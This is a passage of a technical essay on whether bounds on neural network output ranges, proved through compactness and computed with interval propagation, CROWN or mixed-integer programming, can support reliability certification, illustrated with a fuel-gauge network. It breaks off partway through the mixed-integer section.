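# Whether bounds on the range of neural network outputs can support certification of AI reliability

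## Output ranges, reliability and the inference from one to the other

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, these values are fixed, and the network computes a single function f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ from lists of n numbers to lists of m numbers. The mathematician Gitta Kutyniok (2025), in *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?*, calls such a network "a purely mathematical object", open to the ordinary tools of analysis.

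Analysis can determine which outputs a function can produce. Someone who computes this set for a neural network and finds it bounded may infer that the network's behaviour is under control and that an engineer could certify it as reliable. Whether that conclusion follows matters in practice. Railway companies, for instance, still keep AI out of safety-critical functions, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who all work for the train maker Alstom.

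### The terms, and a fuel gauge

A small network might estimate how full a fuel tank is from the voltage of a float sensor, the tilt of the vehicle and the temperature of the fuel. It returns one number, with 0 for empty and 1 for full. Its designers intend it for voltages from 0.5 to 4.5 volts, tilts of up to 15 degrees either way and temperatures from −30 to 50 °C. These conditions make up its *operating domain*, X. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe a real case, a network for finding welding defects in photographs. Experts set limits on brightness and allowed the piece to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and to be up to 5 millimetres out of position.

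The *output range* is the exact set of outputs over that domain, f(X) = {f(x) : x ∈ X}. Suppose that for the gauge it runs from 0.03 to 0.98. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, treat computing a guaranteed range as a basic step in verifying a network. Finding the exact range takes a lot of computation, so many methods instead compute an *outer bound*, a set that certainly contains the output range and may be larger. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, such approximations may add values that no real input produces, but they must never leave out a true one. A verification method that follows this rule is *sound*, meaning that it never declares a property proved when the property is false. The resulting bounds are usually loose. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output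 Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, replace a network with a smaller one whose weights are intervals, and find a trade-off between computing time and precision.

Sometimes an outer bound requires no computation. If the last operation in the gauge is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), every output lies between 0 and 1 whatever the weights are, even before training.

A *specification* states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes one as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. A much-studied example concerns a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders and picks the action with the lowest score. If the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and slow while the aircraft itself is fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. For the gauge, three candidates come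 to mind:

- the estimate always lies between 0 and 1;
- if the voltage is below 0.7, the estimate is below 0.1;
- the estimate is always within 0.05 of the true level.

Only the last of these is what a driver wants to know, and it refers to the true fuel level, which is not an input to the network. Checking it therefore requires a model of the tank that relates voltage, tilt and temperature to fuel. Such a model is feasible for a tank, but nobody can write down the equivalent for recognising cats or translating English into Hindi. This is why Albarghouthi considers full functional correctness unrealistic for those tasks and agrees with those who find specifying harder than verifying.

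A *certificate* is a checkable proof, or a statistical statement, that a system meets a specification under listed assumptions. In the robustness literature, the word often has a narrower meaning. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues define a certificate for a single input x as a number c such that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every disturbance δ smaller than c. This definition suits an image classifier, whose label can stay the same when the image changes slightly. It would suit the gauge badly, because a working gauge's reading should change with its input.

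*Reliability* is the probability that a system performs its required function under stated conditions for a stated period. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, similarly ties reliability to the conditions of expected use and to a period that may cover the system's whole life. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) define a failure as a departure from specified or expected behaviour, and assurance as a justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound, such as one in a million demands. That bound limits how often a network fails, whereas a bound on its output range limits the values it produces.

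Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare the typical accuracy target for AI models, 80 to 99 per cent, with the hazard rates that railway standards allow, which range from under one per 100,000 hours at the least demanding level to under one per 100 million hours at the most demanding. Accuracy is measured per decision and hazard rates per hour, so the comparison also requires the number of decisions per hour. A gauge that gives one reading a second and errs once in a million readings errs about every 278 hours. If each error counted as a hazard, the gauge's hazard rate would be about 360 times the least demanding limit.

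### The inference in steps

With these terms the tempting argument looks like this:

1. The outputs of the network over its operating domain form a compact set, which in finite-dimensional space means a closed and bounded one (or they form at least a bounded set).
2. An analyst knows that set, exactly or through an outer bound.
3. So the network's behaviour is limited.
4. So the analyst can certify the network's reliability.

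No one seems to have argued for the whole chain, but parts of it have been published. Di Santi (2025) comes closest to the first three steps in *The Blueprints of Intelligence*. Di Santi models the signals of a physical process, such as the current drawn by a railway switch motor, as a compact set of curves, and infers that the process "cannot produce arbitrary variability". The paper makes no claim about a network's outputs or reliability.

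In a 2025 announcement, the Vienna university TU Wien presents a method for determining a neural network's possible outputs over a given input range as a way to calculate how reliably the network operates and to rule out certain errors. The announcement limits this to small networks and a defined input domain. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025), the research behind the announcement, also assumes a probability distribution for the inputs, which is a much stronger assumption than a known range.

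Each step needs support that the previous one does not provide. Step 1 holds under certain conditions on the network and its inputs, which are met if the network is a continuous function on a compact domain. Step 2 requires either a computation on the actual weights or an argument that the observed outputs reach the edges of the set, because a theorem can prove that the set has edges without showing where they are. Step 3 is true by definition if "limited" means only that outputs stay inside the set. Any stronger meaning requires a separate measurement.

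Most of the missing premises belong to step 4. This step requires a specification and evidence that each output is acceptable for the input that produced it, since two gauges with the same output range can differ greatly in accuracy. Inputs in service must stay within the operating domain, or the analyst must at least know how often they leave it. Unless a proof covers all inputs, the analyst also needs some estimate of how many arrive and how often difficult ones do. The system in the vehicle must also be the one the analyst examined.

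### Three sets that are easy to confuse

Much of the mathematics that sounds relevant to step 1 concerns a set of functions, whereas the gauge's output range is a set of fuel levels. An architecture specifies a network's number of layers and neurons, but not its weights. Each choice of weights gives a function, and all these functions together form the architecture's *realization set*. *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Function Spaces* (2026) describes the realization set as a finite-parameter family inside a much larger function space.

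It is hard to determine whether that family is closed. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, showed that it usually is not, so functions from one architecture can converge to a function that the architecture cannot represent. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, explain how this usually happens when the activation σ is smooth. Two neurons combine to give n[σ(t + 1/n) − σ(t)]. As n grows, the weights grow without bound and this expression approaches the derivative σ′(t), which is generally outside the set.

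Networks with one hidden layer and the ReLU activation, max(0, t), form a closed set when we measure distance by the largest error. Petersen and colleagues conjectured that deeper ReLU networks do too, but Martinet and Bungert disproved this for networks with two hidden layers of 4 and 6 neurons.

Whether an architecture's realization set is closed does not bear on the fuel gauge. The gauge's weights are finite and fixed, so its output range can be a closed interval even if the realization set is not closed. By the universal approximation theorem, a wide enough network can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a compact set, but the existence of an accurate gauge does not mean that training found it. Kutyniok classes such results as describing an architecture's best-case performance and treats the performance of the trained network as a separate problem.

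Test results form yet another set. After k tests the engineers have k outputs, and these sit inside the output range just as the range sits inside any outer bound B:

{f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)} ⊆ f(X) ⊆ B.

Testing finds some of the outputs in a network's range, while sound computation gives a set that contains the whole range. Any finite set of numbers is closed and bounded, and therefore compact. The outputs observed in testing are thus compact for any network, so we can't infer anything about untested inputs from their compactness.

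Di Santi's experiments show how easily the observed set can be mistaken for the full one. For each process, Di Santi picks a reference curve and tracks the largest distance from it seen so far. For switch motors, batteries, heartbeats, sunlight and tides, this distance stopped growing noticeably after about 10 to 40 recordings, and Di Santi reads the plateau as a sign that sampling has found the whole set. But the largest distance in a sample can be smaller than the largest in the full set, and never larger. The proof that the two converge assumes that samples become dense in all the states and conditions of the process, and Di Santi concedes that rare regimes and degraded modes may be missing from real data. Those degraded modes include the one a maintenance engineer cares about, a switch motor about to seize.

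### What "bounded variability" can mean

Step 3 of the inference relies on a phrase with at least three meanings. The first is spread across inputs, which is the largest difference |f(x) − f(x′)| between the outputs for any two inputs in the domain. The output range fully determines this spread, which for the gauge is 0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95.

It does not fix the change per unit of input. Here the relevant quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which

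‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for all pairs of inputs. Imagine that the gauge jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when the voltage moves from 2.00 to 2.01. Then L is at least 60 per volt, and the needle swings across most of the dial on a flicker of sensor noise, yet every output stays within its range. The implication does run the other way: on a domain of diameter D the spread is at most L·D. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce a harsher case, a dashboard photograph in which one pixel turned green changes the network's verdict from red traffic light to green. The possible verdicts form a short, finite list, about as bounded as a set can be.

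The third reading is the difference between repeated runs on the same input. For a fixed function this difference is zero, and Kofnov remarks in the TU Wien announcement that networks usually return the same output for the same input. Systems built on language models often do not, because they choose their words partly at random. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools. They run each task several times and score the agent's consistency on that task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. Such consistency is worth having, but an agent that fails every time gets the maximum score of 1. Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency separately from both task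 success and robustness to changed inputs.

### Every input, or most inputs

Certificates also differ in what they quantify over. A worst-case claim covers every input in the domain. Kwiatkowska and Zhang write the standard verification problem in this form: for all x, if x satisfies the precondition, then f(x) satisfies the postcondition. Whether such a claim is true does not depend on how often each input occurs, so a single counterexample refutes it, however unlikely that input is.

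A probabilistic claim is that, for inputs drawn from a given distribution, the output is acceptable with probability at least 1 − ε. Anderson and Sojoudi, in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, compute a lower bound on that probability for random noise of any given distribution. Kofnov and colleagues bound the whole distribution of outputs by giving lower and upper bounds, for every y, on the probability that the output is at most y. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also mention quantitative verification, which computes the proportion of inputs that satisfy the postcondition. That proportion is a probability only if inputs are spread evenly across the domain, which is rarely true of sensor readings.

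Suppose the gauge reads far too high when the tank is nearly empty and the vehicle tilts by more than 14 degrees, and that this happens in one reading out of 10,000 on ordinary roads. On those roads, the claim "acceptable with probability 0.999" is true, but the worst-case claim is false. If the vehicle moves to a mountain route, this combination may occur every day. The network and its output range are the same, but the probabilistic certificate no longer applies because its distribution no longer describes the inputs. The ISO/IEC (2023) standard on formal methods for neural networks makes a related distinction: statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis.

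Reliability is a probability, so it does not strictly require a worst-case proof, but such a proof gives a tighter bound. Let q be the probability that an input falls outside the operating domain, and assume there are no hardware faults. With a worst-case proof of the right specification, the probability of failure on a single reading is at most q. With a probabilistic certificate that bounds the probability of failure inside the domain by ε, it is at most q + ε, provided that the certificate assumed the right distribution.

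## When the set of outputs is compact

The fuel gauge's outputs over its operating domain form a compact set, as the inference to reliability requires. The proof takes five short steps and does not depend on how well the gauge estimates fuel.

### Covers and continuity

An *open set* contains a small ball around each of its points. An *open cover* of a set A is a collection of open sets that together contain A, and A is *compact* if every open cover has a finite subcollection that still covers A. The interval (0, 1] is not compact. The open intervals (1/n, 2) for n = 1, 2, 3, … cover it, but any finite selection of them has a largest n and misses every point of (0, 1] at or below 1/n. Adding the missing endpoint 0 gives [0, 1], which is compact. In any open cover of [0, 1], a set that contains 0 also contains the points just to its right, and finitely many other sets in the cover are enough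 for the rest.

Nobody can check every cover one by one, but the Heine-Borel theorem provides an easy test. A subset of ℝⁿ is compact exactly when it is bounded and closed, meaning that it contains all the limits of its own points. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 2* sketches why closed and bounded sets are compact. Rectangular boxes are shown to be compact first, by induction on the dimension. Any other closed and bounded set A fits inside a box. Given an open cover of A, we can add the set of all points outside A, which is open because A is closed. The enlarged collection covers the box, so finitely many of its sets also cover the box, and these still cover A if we remove the added set. According to Raman-Sundström (2010) in *A pedagogical history of compactness*, Borel proved a version of the theorem for intervals in an 1894 thesis. Heine did not prove it, but his name became attached because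 a student of Weierstrass noticed a resemblance to an argument Heine had used in 1872.

The gauge's operating domain is the box [0.5, 4.5] × [−15, 15] × [−30, 50] of voltages, tilts and temperatures. It is closed and bounded, hence compact. The gauge is also continuous, because multiplying by weights, adding constants and applying a ReLU or a sigmoid are all continuous operations, and a chain of continuous operations is continuous. For a continuous f, the inputs that f sends into any given open set form a set that is open within the domain X. The proof that f(X) is compact then runs as follows:

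1. Take any open cover of f(X), with members U₁, U₂ and so on, possibly infinitely many.
2. For each member U, collect the inputs that f sends into it. This set, f⁻¹(U), is open within X.
3. These sets of inputs cover X, since the output for every input lies in some U.
4. X is compact, so finitely many of them already cover X.
5. The corresponding finitely many U's contain every output, so they cover f(X).

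Portland State University Library's *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I* gives a second proof that makes the result easier to picture. For any sequence of outputs f(a₁), f(a₂), …, some subsequence of the inputs converges to an input a in the domain, because the domain is compact. By continuity, the matching outputs converge to f(a). The outputs therefore can't converge to a value that the network never produces.

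In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) apply the theorem to networks whose inputs lie in a box [−M, M]ⁿ. They conclude that if such a network has a single output, its value always lies in some interval [−M′, M′] with M′ "large enough". The theorem does not give a value for M′.

### The largest and the smallest output

If a network has one output and f(X) is compact, then the network has a largest and a smallest output. This is the extreme value theorem, which Weierstrass proved for intervals. Since f(X) is bounded, it has a least upper bound s. Since f(X) is closed, it contains s, so some input x gives f(x) = s. The same argument gives a smallest output. The gauge therefore has a highest and a lowest reading, each produced by some combination of voltage, tilt and temperature.

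The range also has no gaps, because a box is connected and a continuous function maps connected sets to connected sets. If the gauge's lowest and highest readings are 0.03 and 0.98, its output range is exactly the interval [0.03, 0.98].

A continuous function on a compact domain is also *uniformly continuous*: for every tolerance ε there is a single distance δ such that any two inputs closer than δ have outputs closer than ε, wherever in the domain they lie. This does not limit how much the output can change per unit of input, because δ can be tiny. If the gauge's output rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over a hundredth of a volt, the gauge is still uniformly continuous, but δ for a tolerance of 0.1 can be at most about 0.0017 volts.

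### Dropping the conditions one at a time

The theorem requires a closed and bounded domain and a continuous function. If the domain is unbounded, outputs can grow without limit. For example, a single ReLU unit, max(0, t), that accepts any real number as input has the output range [0, ∞), which is closed but has no largest member.

A sigmoid with the same unlimited inputs has a bounded output range, but the range is not closed, so it is not compact. The sigmoid's values at 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, and they approach 1 without reaching it. Its range is the open interval (0, 1). The gauge's inputs lie in a compact box, so the number z that enters its final sigmoid stays in some closed interval [a, b]. Its readings therefore fill the compact interval [σ(a), σ(b)], which excludes both 0 and 1. This holds in exact arithmetic, but a computer working in double precision returns exactly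 1 once z reaches 37, because e⁻³⁷ is so small that adding it to 1 gives 1.

Suppose the engineers instead specify voltages strictly between 0.5 and 4.5, so the domain is no longer closed. If the reading rises steadily with voltage, it gets arbitrarily close to its value at 4.5 volts but never reaches it. With layers like the gauge's, the reading still stays bounded, because the function extends continuously to the missing endpoints. A preprocessing step that divides can remove the bound. For example, 1/v is continuous for 0 < v ≤ 1 but has no upper bound there. Requiring closed sets is a minor restriction in practice. Zhou and colleagues point out that when measurements carry any imprecision, nobody can distinguish a set from its closure, which is the set together with all its limits.

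The most common discontinuous step in a neural network is a classifier's choice of the class with the highest score. At the boundary between two classes, an arbitrarily small change in the input can change the answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that a classifier on a box is continuous only if it gives the same answer everywhere. If it were continuous, the inputs for each class would form an open set, and a box cannot be a union of two or more disjoint non-empty open sets. The theorem on continuous images therefore does not apply to any useful classifier. The set of answers is still compact because it is finite, so continuity is sufficient but not necessary for compactness.

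When a network's outputs are numerical, a discontinuous step can make the set of outputs non-compact. Suppose a gate sends inputs in [0, ½) to a sub-network that returns its input unchanged, and inputs in [½, 1] to a sub-network that always returns 0. The output range is [0, ½), which has no largest member. It is still bounded, because there are only two sub-networks and each is continuous on the whole interval [0, 1]. An engineer who needs only an outer bound is unaffected, but one who wants to find the input with the worst (here, largest) output can't, because no such input exists.

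Zhou and colleagues also work out what a trustworthy analysis must do at such a jump. Their example is a classifier on [−1, 1] that returns one class for inputs up to and including 0 and another for inputs above 0. The tightest description that stays valid under small disturbances assigns both classes to the input 0. They prove that for any classifier that returns more than one class, every such description must assign multiple classes to at least one input.

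Heine-Borel also applies only when outputs are lists of finitely many numbers. East Tennessee State University's *Compact Subspaces of the Real Line* gives the standard counterexample in a space of infinite sequences. The counterexample is the set of sequences (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, …) and so on. Each sequence has length 1 and any two lie √2 apart, so the set is closed and bounded. An open ball of radius √2/2 around each sequence contains no other sequence in the set, so no finite number of these balls covers the whole set.

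A bounded set of curves can also fail to be compact. Raman-Sundström uses the powers x, x², x³, … on the interval [0, 1], which all stay between 0 and 1. As the power grows, the curves approach 0 at every x below 1 but remain at 1 for x = 1. This limit has a jump, so no subsequence converges to a continuous curve. The problem doesn't arise for the gauge, which gives a single number. It does matter for Di Santi's account of physical signals, in which the recordings from a switch motor form a compact set of curves. Limits on the motor's current would not be enough to make that set compact, so the account relies on a stronger assumption about how abruptly the current can change.

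### Compactness for free

Every finite set is compact under the definition by covers, because picking one member of the cover that contains each point gives a finite subcover. Fréchet, who named compactness, explicitly included finite sets in one of his definitions, under which a set is compact if it has finitely many points or if each of its infinite subsets has a limit point.

Knowing that a real network's outputs form a compact set gives almost no information about them. The network computes with numbers of limited length, so its set of possible outputs is finite and therefore compact. If a gauge in a vehicle uses the common 32-bit format, for example, its output is one of 2³² bit patterns, about 4.3 billion, of which roughly 1.07 billion represent numbers between 0 and 1. The set of possible readings would be compact over any operating domain, even if the weights were random, a memory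 fault had scrambled them, or the function had jumps. The possible answers of a language model also form a compact set if their length is limited. So does a list of test results, even if the gauge reads 0.9 with the tank empty in 400 of 1,000 tests.

The theorem for real numbers has more content because it excludes some cases, such as the ReLU unit on the whole line. But what it excludes depends on the domain and the kind of function, and engineers fix both before training starts. Every choice of weights for the gauge's architecture passes, whether the resulting gauge is good or bad, so passing can't be evidence that a particular gauge is good.

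### Compact sets of networks

Compactness is harder to obtain, and more useful, for a set of networks. Here each point is a whole function on X, and the distance between two functions is the largest difference between their outputs. Such spaces are infinite-dimensional, so a closed and bounded set need not be compact. By the Arzelà-Ascoli theorem, a set of continuous functions on a closed interval is compact exactly when it is closed, bounded and *equicontinuous*. Bounded here means *equibounded*, meaning that one number K limits the size of every output of every function in the set. Equicontinuous means that for each ε > 0 there is a single δ > 0 such that |s − t| < δ implies |f(s) − f(t)| < ε for every f in the set.

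The powers of x fail this last condition. The curve xⁿ rises by more than 0.63 between 1 − 1/n and 1. This interval shrinks as n grows, so for a tolerance of 0.6, no single δ works for all the curves. Ascoli proved in 1884 that the conditions are sufficient, and Arzelà proved in 1889 that they are necessary.

*Compactness of Neural Networks* (Miyajima and Yamazaki, 2022) extends the theorem to multilayer networks in Mizar, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its criterion for compactness has two conditions, equiboundedness and equicontinuity, and is best read as a criterion for the set together with its limits. For example, the set of all gauges that ignore their inputs and always return some constant strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies both conditions, but gauges in the set can converge to one that always returns 1, which is not in the set.

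Miyajima and Yamazaki then give conditions that one can check layer by layer. Suppose every layer F satisfies

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ D‖x − y‖ and ‖F(x)‖ ≤ K

for all x and y, with the same D and K throughout. Then a network of n such layers changes its output by at most Dⁿ times the change in its input, and its output never exceeds K in size. These shared limits make the set of all such networks equicontinuous and equibounded. The limits can be very loose: with D = 2 and ten layers, an output may change 1,024 times as much as the input. The condition also leaves out ordinary ReLU layers, since K has to hold for every conceivable input and a ReLU layer with any non-zero weight is unbounded. For ReLU networks, one can fall back on a more general version of the result, which asks only that whole networks share a D and a K over a compact input set.

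For networks of one fixed architecture, Petersen and colleagues obtain compactness from a simpler assumption, that every weight and added constant has size at most C. The set of permitted settings is then closed and bounded in a finite-dimensional space, so it is compact by Heine-Borel. If the activation is continuous, so is the map from settings to functions. The set of functions is then the continuous image of a compact set, and the five-step proof applies again with weights in place of inputs.

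Compactness depends on bounding both the multiplying weights and the added constants. If only the multiplying weights are bounded, Petersen and colleagues show that the functions of a ReLU architecture still form a closed set, but not a compact one, because the set includes networks that return the constants 1, 2, 3, … on every input. Without any bound, the set is usually not even closed. Whether a set is closed also depends on how distance is measured. The set of ReLU networks with one hidden layer is closed when distance means largest error, but not when it means average error, because ever steeper ramps can then converge to a sudden step, which no continuous network can produce.

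Petersen and colleagues prove that if networks of the chosen architecture can approach a target function but not reach it, then any sequence of networks whose error tends to the smallest possible value must have weights that grow without limit. Otherwise, infinitely many of the networks would have weights within some bound C, and by compactness the architecture could reach the target. They prove a similar result for training on data. If the best predictor has no closest approximation in the architecture, the weights of networks that nearly minimise the squared error grow without limit as the number of samples increases.

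A result from the same paper bears directly on bounded variability. Petersen and colleagues show that networks of one architecture can have outputs that shrink to zero everywhere while their Lipschitz constants grow to infinity. Three ReLU neurons are enough to build an example:

gₙ(x) = n[max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1/n²) + max(0, x − 2/n²)].

This function is a small triangular bump of height 1/n whose sides have slope n. For n = 1,000, its output range is only [0, 0.001], but on the sides of the bump its output changes 1,000 times as fast as its input. A bound on the weights does limit the slope. For networks with a Lipschitz activation, Petersen and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant by a fixed multiple of Wᴸ, where W is the size of the largest multiplying weight and L is the number of layers.

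If the permitted gauges form a compact set, an engineer mainly learns that a best one exists. A *loss* is a number that scores how bad an output is for the input that produced it. If the average loss depends continuously on the network, the extreme value theorem, now applied to the set of networks, guarantees that some permitted gauge has the smallest average loss and that some permitted gauge has the largest. Both belong to the same compact set, so the engineer cannot tell from compactness alone which of them training has come closer to.

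The gauge ends in a sigmoid, and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so reversing the signs of the last layer's weights and constant turns a gauge that reads f(x) into one that reads 1 − f(x). The reversed gauge shows nearly full when the tank is nearly empty. Its weights have the same magnitudes, so it satisfies the same bound C, and its Lipschitz constant is unchanged. Any compact set that Petersen and colleagues' condition defines for this architecture therefore contains the reversed gauge whenever it contains the original. Even the best gauge in the set may be poor, for instance if C is so small that all the permitted gauges barely respond to voltage.

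### A maximum that nobody has found

The extreme value theorem guarantees that a single trained gauge has a highest reading. Its proof shows that f(X) has a least upper bound and that some input attains it, but gives no procedure for finding the bound or the input.

The maximum value is easier to compute than an input that attains it. *Toward a clarity of the extreme value theorem* (Katz, Katz and Kudryk, 2014) presents a version of the theorem in constructive mathematics, where a proof that something exists must include a way to produce it. This version also requires a *modulus of continuity*, a rule for how close two inputs must be for their outputs to agree to a given accuracy. For a function on [0, 1], suppose the rule is that outputs differ by less than 2⁻ᵏ whenever inputs differ by less than 2⁻ᵃ, where a depends on k. If the function is evaluated at more than 2ᵃ evenly spaced points,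 every output lies within 2⁻ᵏ of one of the computed values, so the largest computed value lies within 2⁻ᵏ of the true maximum. A known Lipschitz constant provides such a rule. The ordinary theorem assumes only that the function is continuous, which guarantees that a rule exists but doesn't provide one.

Without the rule, an analyst can still evaluate the function on finer and finer grids. *Fun with "Analysis I"* (2007) uses this idea in a "programmer proof" of the extreme value theorem, in which the maxima over finite sets of points approach the true maximum. If each grid includes the previous one, the largest value found so far never falls and is bounded above, so it converges, but the analyst may not know when it is close enough to the limit to stop. Brattka (2016), in *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach*, recounts a result that Turing observed and Specker proved in 1949,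 that a computer can generate an increasing, bounded sequence of numbers whose limit no computer can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. Specker built the sequence from the halting problem, the task of deciding which programs eventually stop. A fuel gauge is unlikely to produce such a sequence, but the result shows that no general method can decide when to stop from the increasing values alone.

Finding where the maximum occurs is harder than computing its value. Katz and colleagues use the function f(x) = ax on [0, 1], where a is a number whose sign nobody has determined. Its maximum value is the larger of 0 and a. If a is known to be smaller in size than 10⁻¹², the maximum is 0 to within 10⁻¹². But the maximum occurs at 1 if a is positive and at 0 if a is negative, so the uncertainty about its location spans the entire domain. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (2023) describes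 the practical compromise, which is to compute an input whose output is within a chosen ε of the maximum. That would satisfy an engineer who wants to know how high the gauge can read, but perhaps not one who wants to know which conditions cause the highest reading, because two very different combinations of tilt and temperature can produce almost the same reading.

Brattka reports an even stronger result, which Lacombe and Specker proved in the 1950s. There is a function on [0, 1] whose values a computer can calculate to any accuracy but which attains its maximum at no computable point. This cannot happen with an ordinary ReLU network if its weights and the edges of the input box are rational numbers. Such a network divides the box into finitely many flat-sided pieces and is linear on each, so it attains its maximum at a corner of some piece, and that corner's coordinates are also rational.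 A finite search over the pieces would find both the maximum and its location, so the obstacle is the amount of computation.

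## How the output range of a trained network is computed

Searching every corner of a ReLU network's linear pieces for the highest output is practical only for small networks, because larger ones usually have too many pieces. Most tools therefore compute an outer bound quickly and then tighten it for as long as time allows.

Suppose the fuel gauge's hidden layers use ReLU. Its final sigmoid is increasing, so an analyst only has to bound the score z that enters it. Readings from 0.03 to 0.98 correspond to scores from about −3.48 to 3.89.

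### Interval propagation

*Interval propagation* takes a trained network and an interval for each input, and returns an interval for each output. It goes through the network one operation at a time, replacing each number with an interval that must contain it. Multiplying [l, u] by a positive weight w gives [wl, wu], and multiplying by a negative weight gives [wu, wl]. Intervals are added by summing their lower ends and their upper ends separately. ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The method is sound because the result always contains the output range, but the result is usually wider than that range. Interval propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

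A network with two hidden neurons shows why:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1].

Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU returns a value in [0, 1] and the sum lies in [0, 2]. But y is the absolute value of x, so its true range is [0, 1]. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other. Interval arithmetic allows this because it keeps a separate interval for each quantity and does not track that x and −x depend on the same input.

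Splitting the input at 0 recovers the true range. On [−1, 0], the first ReLU is always 0 and the second lies in [0, 1]. On [0, 1], the second is always 0 and the first lies in [0, 1]. The output range is [0, 1] on each half, so the full range is also [0, 1].

In a deep network the error compounds, because each layer starts from the previous layer's box, which includes combinations of values that no input produces. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give the example of a system that repeatedly updates a pair of numbers. Each step rotates the pair by 45 degrees about zero, shrinks it to 85 per cent of its length and adds a disturbance proportional to some small ε. The true pair never gets further than about 4.7ε from zero. But the smallest upright square that contains a square rotated by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide, so the box grows by a factor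 of 0.85 × 1.41 = 1.2 at every step. Its half-width is about 13ε after 10 steps and 22,700ε after 50, and it grows without limit. This is the *wrapping effect*, which Ramon Moore described in the 1960s.

### Linear relaxation

One remedy is to keep track of how each quantity depends on the input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, do this with straight lines in a method called CROWN. It takes a network, a central input x₀ and a radius ε, and returns a lower and an upper bound on each output for all inputs within ε of x₀. To get an upper bound, it proceeds as follows:

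1. For each neuron, find an interval [l, u] that contains the number entering its activation.
2. Choose two straight lines that enclose the activation on that interval. For a ReLU with l < 0 < u, the upper line is u(t − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αt for some slope α between 0 and 1. If the interval doesn't contain 0 in its interior, the ReLU is already linear there and needs no approximation.
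3. Work backwards from the output. Replace each activation with its upper line where its coefficient is positive, and with its lower line where it is negative.
4. What remains is a linear function of the inputs. If each input may move by ε independently, its maximum is its value at x₀ plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

A lower bound is computed by the same steps with the two lines swapped. The resulting bounds are sound because each replacement can only loosen them. They are not exact in general, because a straight line can't match a bent function everywhere.

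For the absolute-value network, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. They add up to 1 because the x terms cancel. The lower lines αx and −αx add up to 0 if both neurons use the same slope. The relaxation then gives the output bounds [0, 1] without splitting.

A slightly different network is harder:

g(x) = ReLU(x + ½) − 2 ReLU(x), for x in [−1, 1].

This function is 0 up to x = −½, rises to ½ at x = 0 and falls to −½ at x = 1. Its range is therefore [−½, ½], while intervals give [−2, 1½]. The relaxation finds the lower end exactly, but its upper bound is the maximum of ¾(x + 1) − 2αx, which depends on the slope α. With α = 0 the bound is 1½, the same as with intervals. The best slope, 3/8, gives ¾, which is still above the true maximum of ½.

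Much of the progress since 2018 has come from choosing these lines better. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, adjusts the slopes in all layers together by gradient ascent (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It also adds *cutting planes*, extra linear inequalities that exclude some of the impossible combinations the lines allow. Other tools use *zonotopes*, sets in which each quantity is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Because x and −x depend on the same unknowns, their sum is exactly zero.

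Zhang and colleagues used the original version of CROWN to compute bounds for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They note that the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest input change that alters the answer of a network with 300 neurons.

### Exact search by mixed-integer programming

A ReLU has only two modes: it either passes its input through or returns 0. A binary variable can record which, so a ReLU network over a box becomes a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a number a in [l, u], with l < 0 < u, enters a ReLU, its output z satisfies

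z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ ut, z ≤ a − l(1 − t), with t equal to 0 or 1.

These constraints force z = a when t = 1 and z = 0 when t = 0. Unlike CROWN's lines, they describe the ReLU exactly.

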